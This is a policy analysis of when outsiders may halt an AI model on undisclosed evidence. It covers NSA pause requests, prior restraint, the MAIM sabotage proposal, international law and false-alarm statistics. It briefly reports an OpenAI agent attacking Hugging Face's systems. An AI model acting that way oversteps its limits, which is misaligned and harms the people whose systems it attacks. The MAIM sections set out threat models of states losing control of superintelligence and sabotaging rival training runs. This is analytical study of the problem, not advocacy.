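- *What foreign governments could do.* Officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. The NSA might know how close Chinese codebreakers were, or whether they had already got into a company's network.

There is no public evidence that the NSA relied on secret knowledge of this kind. It might simply have read the companies' reports and judged the risk differently. It is also unknown how much the NSA told the companies about its reasons, whether it threatened consequences if they refused, and when the pause would end.

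If the reports are right, the request achieved a lot without an order, as supporters of warnings would predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that encryption was a special case and that it was right for the government to decide who sees what and when.

But the pause also had drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind. Cryptographers and AI researchers were frustrated that leading American companies had stopped work just as everyone needed to know which algorithms were weak. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that foreign companies would carry on regardless, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it may want to use a weakness that everyone else wants fixed. Soghoian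 told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

A company that agrees to a private request has no order to appeal. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role to a "secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such requests may also not stay voluntary. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

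### Whether blocking a release restrains speech

In the United States, opponents of a stop power also have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model or its answers count as speech, an order blocking the model's release looks like a prior restraint.

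The argument draws on a 1990s dispute over encryption, in which Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a program called Snuffle and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal court agreed with him that the program's source code was speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the case to distinguish training algorithms from model weights. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in code that other people read and discuss. It probably does not protect a model's weights, since they instruct a machine and mean almost nothing to a reader.

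The model's answers are harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, partly because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. Someone who uses Claude to draft a pamphlet would then have a free-speech interest in keeping Claude available. Critics could add that a court can't easily regulate a language model without also regulating speech, because the model's function is to produce expression.

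Mark and Scher answer that even if the First Amendment applies, courts would probably allow a licensing system for releases if it had proper procedural safeguards. They call such a system an administrative prior restraint. The Supreme Court described the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor may hold up a film only briefly before a court reviews the decision, the review must be prompt, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

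If courts applied that test to AI models, a well-designed licensing law would do better under it than the June order. Anthropic received a letter without published criteria and would have had to start any court case itself. Lieu's bill might also have trouble, because it sets no deadline for the court to rule.

A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher call such a ban a classic prior restraint, which a court would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. An order to keep cryptographic discoveries secret could face that test, and the companies' statement that there was no immediate threat would make it harder for the government to pass. This may be one reason for the NSA to prefer a request, though that explanation does not appear in the reporting.

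### An operator with reason to doubt the warning

The position depends on operators believing the warnings they receive, and a company racing its competitors has good reasons to doubt them. The warning may come from a rival that would gain from a pause, or from officials already in a dispute with the company. If the outsider withholds the evidence, the company can't check whether the warning is true.

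Suppose a week's pause would cost a company $30 million. If the danger is real, carrying on will cost the company $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. The company has seen no evidence and thinks there is a 10% chance that the warning is right. On average, pausing would save it $20 million, which is less than the pause costs, so it carries on. Pausing would also save everyone else $200 million on average, but that money doesn't appear in the company's accounts. If the outsider shares enough evidence to raise the company's estimate to 50%, pausing saves the company $100 million on average, so it has good reason to stop. These invented figures show that a sensible company could ignore a warning the public would want it to heed, and that warnings are weakest when outsiders don't share their evidence.

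Competition for customers and investors makes a pause more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes, and needed to convince investors that they were growing quickly. They can still be cautious under this pressure. In September OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the Astra model's strongest hacking abilities, but it was acting on its own assessment of its own model, which it had good reason to believe.

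Operators can be slow to react even to warning signs in their own systems. OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outsider's warning would not have helped much if nobody at the company had acted on it in time.

An outsider whose private warning fails could still warn the public. The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, telling organisations that handle sensitive government information to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies without describing them. Tsai (2026) collects the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, but that he couldn't share all the details. British officials confirmed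 an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Eight large technology companies backed the advice.

People who had not seen the evidence could give the warning some weight because others who had seen it vouched for it. The secrecy still caused trouble. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies that supported the warning were being asked to protect their own systems, which most had planned to do eventually. By contrast, a public warning about a profitable model would ask its operator to give up revenue, so the operator would have good reason to publicly dispute the warning.

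## The position that rivals may act themselves

A government that warns a foreign state about its AI project has nobody to appeal to if the state ignores the warning. No regulator can give orders to both the United States and China, and neither country is likely to shut down its best model because a foreign court told it to. Some writers expect states to disable each other's projects instead, and think the threat of this could keep all of them cautious. A company that fears a competitor's model can appeal to courts and regulators that have power over both companies, and the law gives it far less freedom to act alone than a state has.

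### Why a state might disable a rival's project

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch its nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return.

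Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might quickly develop weapons that no one else could counter, and perhaps a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Other states therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control. Promises would do little to reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

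The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, which makes lasting dominance by either seem unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very fast during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished. If every state expects this, racing for superintelligence is no longer worthwhile, and they may all slow down without signing anything. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

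### From spying to open hostilities

The paper describes a series of increasingly severe actions. A state begins by spying on the project, then secretly interferes with it. If that fails, it may move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

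They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and let each other inspect data centres. They would build those data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

States have sabotaged each other's weapons projects before. Barnett and Scher list the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and US interference with North Korea's. None of those targets had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with, as the United States and China both do.

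For MAIM to work, states must be able to see roughly what their rivals are building and to damage a project without starting a war. The target also has to know what conduct would provoke an attack, or it can't avoid one.

Barnett and Scher add a condition about speed. A state has to detect and stop a forbidden project within the rival's *breakout time*, the time the rival would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level:

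time to detect + time to decide + time to disrupt < breakout time

Suppose a government needs a month to notice a project, two weeks to decide what to do and six weeks to disrupt it, which is about three months in total. It can stop a rival that needs six months to break out, but not one that needs two months. Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, or shorten the detection time by allowing monitoring.

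Another difficulty, which Barnett and Scher note, is that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough that rival states could still spy on the projects and sabotage them. It is hard to see how engineers could meet both requirements.

### Mistaken intelligence

A state that sabotages a foreign AI project will usually rely on evidence it hasn't disclosed, because much of the evidence comes from spies. It can't ask the operator for an explanation without revealing what it knows. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a state could misread such evidence. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless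 project, and China might retaliate.

Analysts could also miss a real danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which satellites cannot observe.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND, made a similar criticism soon after the proposal came out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they feared that each side would study the other's projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

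Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their escalation ladder and inspections would make a frightened government less likely to go straight to war.

This is a fair point, since governments were misreading their rivals long before anyone proposed MAIM. But a government that has prepared to sabotage a rival's AI system and publicly said it will do so may act on a weak report that it would otherwise have kept checking. The risk also rises with the number of states that can act alone, because the most alarmed state will tend to act first.

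### Red lines that are hard to see

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as recognisable as a nuclear launch, because it advances in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. David Abecassis objects, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Refining MAIM* (2025), that a state that waited for this would be reacting as late as possible. (Barnett and Scher also work at MIRI.) He fears that this process could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years.

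A developer might also approach the line without meaning to. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer only wanted to sell it to software companies. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies' predictions are likely to be worse.

Abecassis also thinks the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it may need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That could work in a slow race if the spying is good enough from the start.

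They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. If a state misjudges the line, they say, it will learn of its mistake from the first small act of sabotage.

However, Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if the target can't tell who sabotaged it. It is hard for sabotage to be both anonymous and a warning. Engineers whose training run keeps failing for no obvious reason will probably look for a bug, and may never suspect that they have alarmed a foreign government. To send a message, the attacker has to admit what it did and explain roughly what it objected to, which means giving up some of the secrecy that made the attack safe.

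### Retaliation and partial success

The threat of American nuclear retaliation can also be used as an argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could invite nuclear retaliation under 2018 US nuclear policy, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack.

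Hendrycks and Khoja again answer with the ladder, since an attacker can begin with an attack too small to start a war over. But small attacks may achieve little. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly.

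Larger attacks also have practical limits. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this suggests. The most advanced training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state must spend money on defences instead of research.

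A delay might allow time for negotiations or safety research, but it is a much smaller achievement than preventing superintelligence. As MIRI's Abecassis says, a state that expects to win permanent dominance is unlikely to give up just because sabotage might delay it.

### Hidden computing and secret races

Sabotage would become harder if developers could train models underground or spread the work across many sites. Defenders also learn from each attack which weakness to fix, so Barnett and Scher wonder whether attackers might eventually run out of methods. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from July 2025, argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable".

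The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide their work. In AI Frontiers, Arnold expects them to step up counter-espionage and perhaps spread false information to look less advanced than they are. Spying would also cause friction, because an agent monitoring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state buries its data centres and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a state might also bury a data centre because it has just heard that foreigners plan to attack it. Barnett and Scher suggest preventing this problem with an early agreement, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines.

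Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient without restricting the pace of progress.

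The disagreement is largely about whether a small lead can suddenly become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, over many small steps, so that no country ever has to strike immediately or lose everything. That would leave little reason to attack anyone's data centre. But rivals would have good reason to fear a hidden data centre if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion.

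### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The invented growth rates below show how that can happen.

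| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | US 5%, China 5% | US 1%, China 6% |
| **US sabotages** | US 6%, China 1% | US 2%, China 2% |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 6% by sabotaging and 5% by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2% by sabotaging and 1% by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2% each, when they could have had 5% each by cooperating.

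This counts against MAIM, whose supporters hope that fear of sabotage will make states hold back. In Root's simplest game, states carry out the sabotage. Root finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse, although repetition often helps players learn to cooperate in games like this. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also make it worse. The outlook improves when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

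Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes that the United States is ahead, and gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to cause such a delay, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

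Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. Even countries that stopped trying to dominate each other might rush to build superintelligence for the money, and build it badly. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international agreement that let countries monitor each other's AI work and halt it together. They think a sabotage regime might develop into such an agreement if states gradually accepted more monitoring.

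### What international law allows

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Current law offers little support for this argument, because the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence only against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. Two law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to meet that standard. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, but a state that acted now would have to justify its actions under the existing rules.

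Some sabotage falls short of force. Corn and Jensen, who stress that they are not recommending it, think a carefully limited operation to corrupt a rival's training data might break no rule. But it could violate the *ban on intervention*, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They say this depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

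This complicates MAIM, because the more clearly a state uses sabotage to make a rival change its AI policy, the more the sabotage looks like coercion. Some governments also hold that interfering with computers in their territory can violate their sovereignty even without coercion. According to Lawfare, Britain does not accept this as a separate rule.

Secrecy makes the ban hard for either side to invoke. The victim needs to show who attacked it and why, and covert sabotage is designed to hide both. The attacker might claim that the victim's project was itself an unlawful plan to coerce other states, but the proof would be in intelligence the attacker doesn't want to disclose.

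A state can sometimes take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be unlawful, to make another state stop breaking international law. The other state must have broken the law first, and Corn and Jensen think that AI research rarely breaks it. Before acting, the state should also normally call on the other state to stop, which is hard to do without revealing what it knows. The Czech Republic says that a state doesn't have to disclose its evidence to justify countermeasures. But the state must assess the facts reasonably, and if it gets them wrong, it may itself be breaking the law.

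The *plea of necessity* fits the fear of a dangerous AI project better, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains that it can also cover dangers that private parties create, which matters because companies build most frontier models. But under Article 25 of the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". It also must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.

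A state also can't plead necessity if it helped create the danger, which would be a problem for a country that was itself racing towards superintelligence. The plea can't excuse aggression either, so it wouldn't help a government that launched missiles at a data centre.

Secret evidence makes the plea of necessity even harder to use. The Czech government says the peril must be clearly established, but an outsider who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell whether the danger was imminent or whether a warning would have been enough. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that states could use necessity as a pretext for interfering with foreign computer systems, and describes the potential for escalation as extremely high.

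### A company that attacks a competitor

A company can't use any of these arguments, because they apply only to states. If OpenAI's engineers broke into Google's computers to stop a training run, they would commit a crime even if the run was dangerous. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to damage one deliberately. It makes an exception for lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but none for well-intentioned private companies. Most other rich countries have similar laws.

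The engineers might argue that they had no choice. American courts are reluctant to accept that defence, and it fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative. A company that could have called the government would nearly always have had an alternative. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but wrecking a competitor's training run goes far beyond looking for a flaw so that someone can fix it.

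A company may defend its own machines. Hugging Face was free to block OpenAI's agents from its systems in July, for example, but that gave it no right to break into OpenAI's. A bill first introduced in Congress in 2017 would have let victims of hacking pursue attackers outside their own networks, but it never passed. Courts have approved some private operations to take down criminals' servers, but they gave that approval beforehand.

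These rules are sensible even for someone who takes AI dangers very seriously. A developer that hacked a competitor would be acting on evidence that nobody else had checked, would profit if the competitor failed, and would learn the competitor's secrets in the process.

### Competitors acting together

Suppose three developers decide that a fourth has become reckless, and agree not to sell it computing power or share research with it until it pauses training. The agreement could violate antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors that harm competition, even though no one has hacked anything.

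Under US antitrust law, good intentions do not excuse competitors who agree to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled against them because, even if the copying was illegal, they had no authority to punish it themselves.

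Judges now assess many boycotts case by case and might accept a narrow agreement about a danger that an outside tester had confirmed. But the developers would take a considerable risk, because a company that wins an antitrust case in the United States can recover three times its losses. European law also restricts agreements between competitors, with exceptions for some that benefit consumers.

Sharing technical information about a jailbreak is much safer than agreeing how to treat a competitor. Companies can warn each other about a flaw and then each decide what to do. If the public needs them to act together, Congress could give them legal protection, as the Defense Production Act already does for some government-supervised industry agreements.

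### What a rival can lawfully do

The simplest option is to warn the operator privately. If that fails, the rival can warn the public, but the warning needs to be accurate because the operator can sue over false claims that damage its business.

A rival can also report the danger to the government. American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask officials to act, even if they do it together and hope to hurt a competitor. The companies that reportedly called the White House about Fable 5 in June could probably rely on this rule. The protection doesn't cover a *sham*, in which a company uses the process itself to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

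A rival can sue, but it usually has to show that it has suffered harm itself or soon will, so a general fear for public safety is not enough. It might sue because the operator's model attacked its systems, or because the operator won customers by falsely advertising the model as safe. Either way, it would normally have to show the operator its evidence, and it may be unwilling to do so if it wants to protect its research methods.

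A rival that also supplies the operator's computing power can cut it off if their contract allows, for example when the operator's model is attacking other people's computers. If the rival is wrong about the facts or the contract, it may have to pay for the operator's losses. A supplier that dominates its market also has less freedom to turn away a competitor. The operator loses its computing power whether or not the rival is right, so the rival should at least tell the operator which term it thinks the operator broke and how to get the service back.

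### A rival with mixed motives

Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. Such conflicts of interest will be common, because the companies best able to test a frontier model often sell one of their own.

A dispute over pipes for electrical wiring shows how a real safety concern can serve a commercial purpose. In 1980 a private association in the United States was considering whether its widely used electrical code should approve plastic pipes, which can give off toxic fumes when they burn. Makers of steel pipes packed the association's meeting with people they had recruited to vote against the plastic ones, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel pipe makers in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

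The steel companies were entitled to warn about the fire risk, but they should not have controlled the decision. The same division of roles would suit AI. Rivals are useful because they want to find a competitor's flaws and may pay for tests that nobody else would run. Officials who ignored every report from a competitor would lose some of their best-informed sources. But the rival should not decide how serious the flaw is or what should happen to the model.

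A government reporting channel could start by requiring the rival to declare its interests, including investments in the operator, contracts with it, and products of its own that would benefit from a stop. Officials should also ask when the rival found the flaw and whether it has told the operator. A company that discovered a jailbreak in March and reported it the day before its competitor's launch in June would need to explain the delay.

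Next, the rival would give its full method to an independent evaluator, who would repeat the test on the operator's model, on weaker models and on the rival's own. If all of them failed in the same way, stopping only one would send customers to the others without making anyone much safer. Testing the rival's model would also discourage companies from reporting flaws they had left unfixed in their own products.

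Finally, there should be *penalties for knowingly false reports*. It is already a federal crime to knowingly lie to a US agency about something that matters to its decision. These penalties should not cover honest mistakes, or companies would report only when they were certain, and some real dangers would go unreported.

Penalties do little to stop a company from describing a small flaw accurately but in alarming language, which could lead officials to think the flaw is more serious than it is. The evaluator's assessment would help, and officials could also keep a record of how earlier reports turned out. If a company's last four urgent warnings had all been about minor flaws, officials would have good reason to wait for the retest before acting on the fifth.

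## How much weight evidence the operator cannot see should carry

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man starting across an unsafe bridge when nobody has time to warn him. Mill thought anyone, including an official, could seize the man and turn him back without really taking away his freedom, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the man knew the bridge was unsafe, he would want them to stop him.

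Mill allowed much less interference when the bridge was only possibly unsafe. The man might have a good reason to take the risk, and only he could judge that, so other people should warn him and let him decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) uses the same bridge to explain *soft paternalism*, the view that people may hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, they have to let him go.

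An AI operator asked to stop its system on evidence it cannot see is like a bus driver approaching a bridge with forty passengers. The driver crossed the bridge this morning and says it is fine. A woman standing in the road insists that it is about to collapse, but she won't say who told her.

The woman can't assume that the driver would agree with her if he knew what she knows. He may have seen the same crack and decided it was harmless, much as Anthropic did with Amazon's jailbreak. The passengers make her case stronger, because Mill's advice to warn and stand back applied to people who risk only themselves. Mill thought harm to others could justify interference, though not always. But he also assumed that the bridge was unsafe, and she may be wrong about that.

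Mill's discussion of poisons is closer to the problem of a model that helps both hackers and the people defending against them. People buy poisons for useful purposes as well as for murder, and a restriction affects all buyers. Mill warned that governments can more easily abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because almost anything people are free to do might make some crime easier. He preferred that sellers record who bought a poison and why. A developer that checks its customers' identities and keeps logs does something similar.

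### A rule for when to stop

None of this shows how likely a collapse has to be before the woman may block the bus. Supporters of stopping first weigh the likely harm against the cost of a stop. A fuller version of their rule also allows for a stop that prevents only part of the harm. An intervener should stop the system if

p × r × L > C

where

- p is the chance that the system will cause the harm if it keeps running
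- r is the share of the harm that a stop would prevent
- L is the size of the harm
- C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose a model might help criminals carry out an attack that would cost $50 billion. Stopping the model would cost $1 billion. If the danger is real, the stop would prevent 80% of the harm, or $40 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The figures here and in the other worked examples below are invented.

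Doctors use the same reasoning. They may treat suspected malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, describe a formula for the threshold that dates from the 1970s:

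threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + cost of wrongly doing nothing ÷ cost of wrongly acting)

In the example, wrongly leaving the model on costs $39 billion more than stopping it, and wrongly stopping it costs $1 billion. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 39), which is 2.5% again.

The share of the harm that a stop would prevent, r, is easy to forget. It is small if attackers can switch to another model. They perhaps could have done so in June, when Anthropic's retesting found that weaker models could do the same things. If r is only 5%, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 40%.

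The cost of a stop also depends on timing. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A week's halt in the first month could therefore cost far more than the same halt a year later.

Some of the harm from a false alarm comes later, when people stop believing warnings. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). That rate is tolerable because people lose only an hour by sheltering, while a missed tornado can kill them. But in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that deaths and injuries were higher in places that had had more false alarms recently. Stopping a frontier model is much more disruptive than sheltering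 for an hour, and an operator that has lost two weeks of sales to a false alarm may be slower to cooperate next time.

Often nobody can put a figure on L. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting with the probability and asking how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other. If officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, they should stop it only if wrongly leaving it on would be at least 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping it (95 ÷ 5). An operator and an official could sensibly argue about that ratio even if neither could say how much harm an attack would do.

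They still need a reasonable estimate of the probability, and experts are often bad at this. Nixon and colleagues reanalysed a study of 553 medical practitioners, who tended to overestimate how likely patients were to have a disease, before and after seeing test results. Those diseases were familiar and the tests well studied, whereas officials judging a new kind of danger from a new model have much less information.

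### What the operator's answer can change

Suppose officials initially think there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. They then receive an intelligence report that is ten times more likely to appear if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. They should therefore multiply the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9.2%. This is well above the 2.5% threshold, so they should stop the model.

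Suppose the operator then sees the report and provides logs that are ten times more likely if the model is harmless than if it is not. The odds go back to 1:99.

| Evidence considered | Chance that the danger is real | Harm a stop prevents, on average | Decision, if a stop costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | $0.4 billion | Leave it running |
| The intervener's report | 9.2% | $3.7 billion | Stop it |
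| The report and the operator's logs | 1% | $0.4 billion | Leave it running |

Officials who never showed the operator the report would make the wrong decision, even if they read their whole file carefully and reasoned perfectly from it.

The officials' estimate that the report is ten times more likely if the danger is real also depends on facts the operator may know better than they do. Suppose the report describes a burst of strange traffic from the model, which officials would expect from 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The operator might know that a routine software update causes the same burst in 20% of harmless models. The report would then be only 2.5 times more likely if the danger is real, and the probability of danger would be just under 2.5% instead of 9.2%. The officials should then leave the model running, even though nobody has shown that the report was false.

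The best reason to give undisclosed evidence less weight is that the people most likely to know an innocent explanation never see it. Secrecy doesn't make the evidence less accurate. The more innocent explanations there could be, the more weight it should lose. Strange traffic has many, but a recording of a criminal group using the model to break into a power company has few, so officials can rely on the recording more heavily even if the operator never hears it.

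The operator's evidence needs the same scrutiny. A statement that the company takes safety seriously is worthless as evidence, because the company would make it whether or not the model was dangerous. Logs are stronger evidence if they would have looked different had the model been dangerous, and if the operator couldn't have altered them.

### Why more watchers mean more false alarms

Several agencies, states and companies may be watching the same model, and each might be able to get it stopped. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the problem with this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most mistaken of them tends to take it. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside. Thomas Austin, the landowner who did,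 reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, the curse arises even though everyone wants what is best for all and each person's estimate of a step's value is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly think the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one will think so about half the time. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get more accurate, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value, and whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate.

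When any one of several parties can block a step, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it happens. For example, each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If several outsiders can each stop an AI model, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it keeps running.

If ten observers independently examine a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If one alarm is enough to take the model offline, it goes offline in the other 40% of cases. Requiring at least two alarms reduces this to about 8.6%.

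The drawback is that officials will miss more real dangers. If each observer has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger, the chance that at least one of the ten notices it is about 97%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 85%. The last column of the table uses the earlier figures for harm and cost, and an assumed rate of 1 dangerous model in 100.

| Alarms needed for a stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped | Average result per model examined |
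|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% | Loss of $18 million |
| Two | 8.6% | 85% | Gain of $246 million |
| Three | 1.2% | 62% | Gain of $229 million |

Requiring two alarms works best here, but that depends on how common dangerous models are. If 1 model in 10 were dangerous, acting on a single alarm would be better, because missed dangers would do more harm than the extra false alarms. A legislature that required two sources by statute would be guessing how common dangerous models are.

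### When the observers share a mistake

The figures in the table apply when the observers make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same informant, they will all be right or wrong together, so safe models will go offline 5% of the time and dangerous ones 30%, whether officials require one alarm or ten. A shared source removes the curse along with nearly all the benefit of having ten observers.

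The greater risk is that officials won't realise that the source is shared. In the example, an alarm is six times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't (30% against 5%). If two observers independently raise the alarm, that is 36 times as likely when the danger is real, which raises a 1% estimate to about 27%. If the second observer was only repeating what the first one's informant had said, the estimate should be 5.7%. Officials may have faced this problem in June, when several companies besides Amazon called them about Fable 5.

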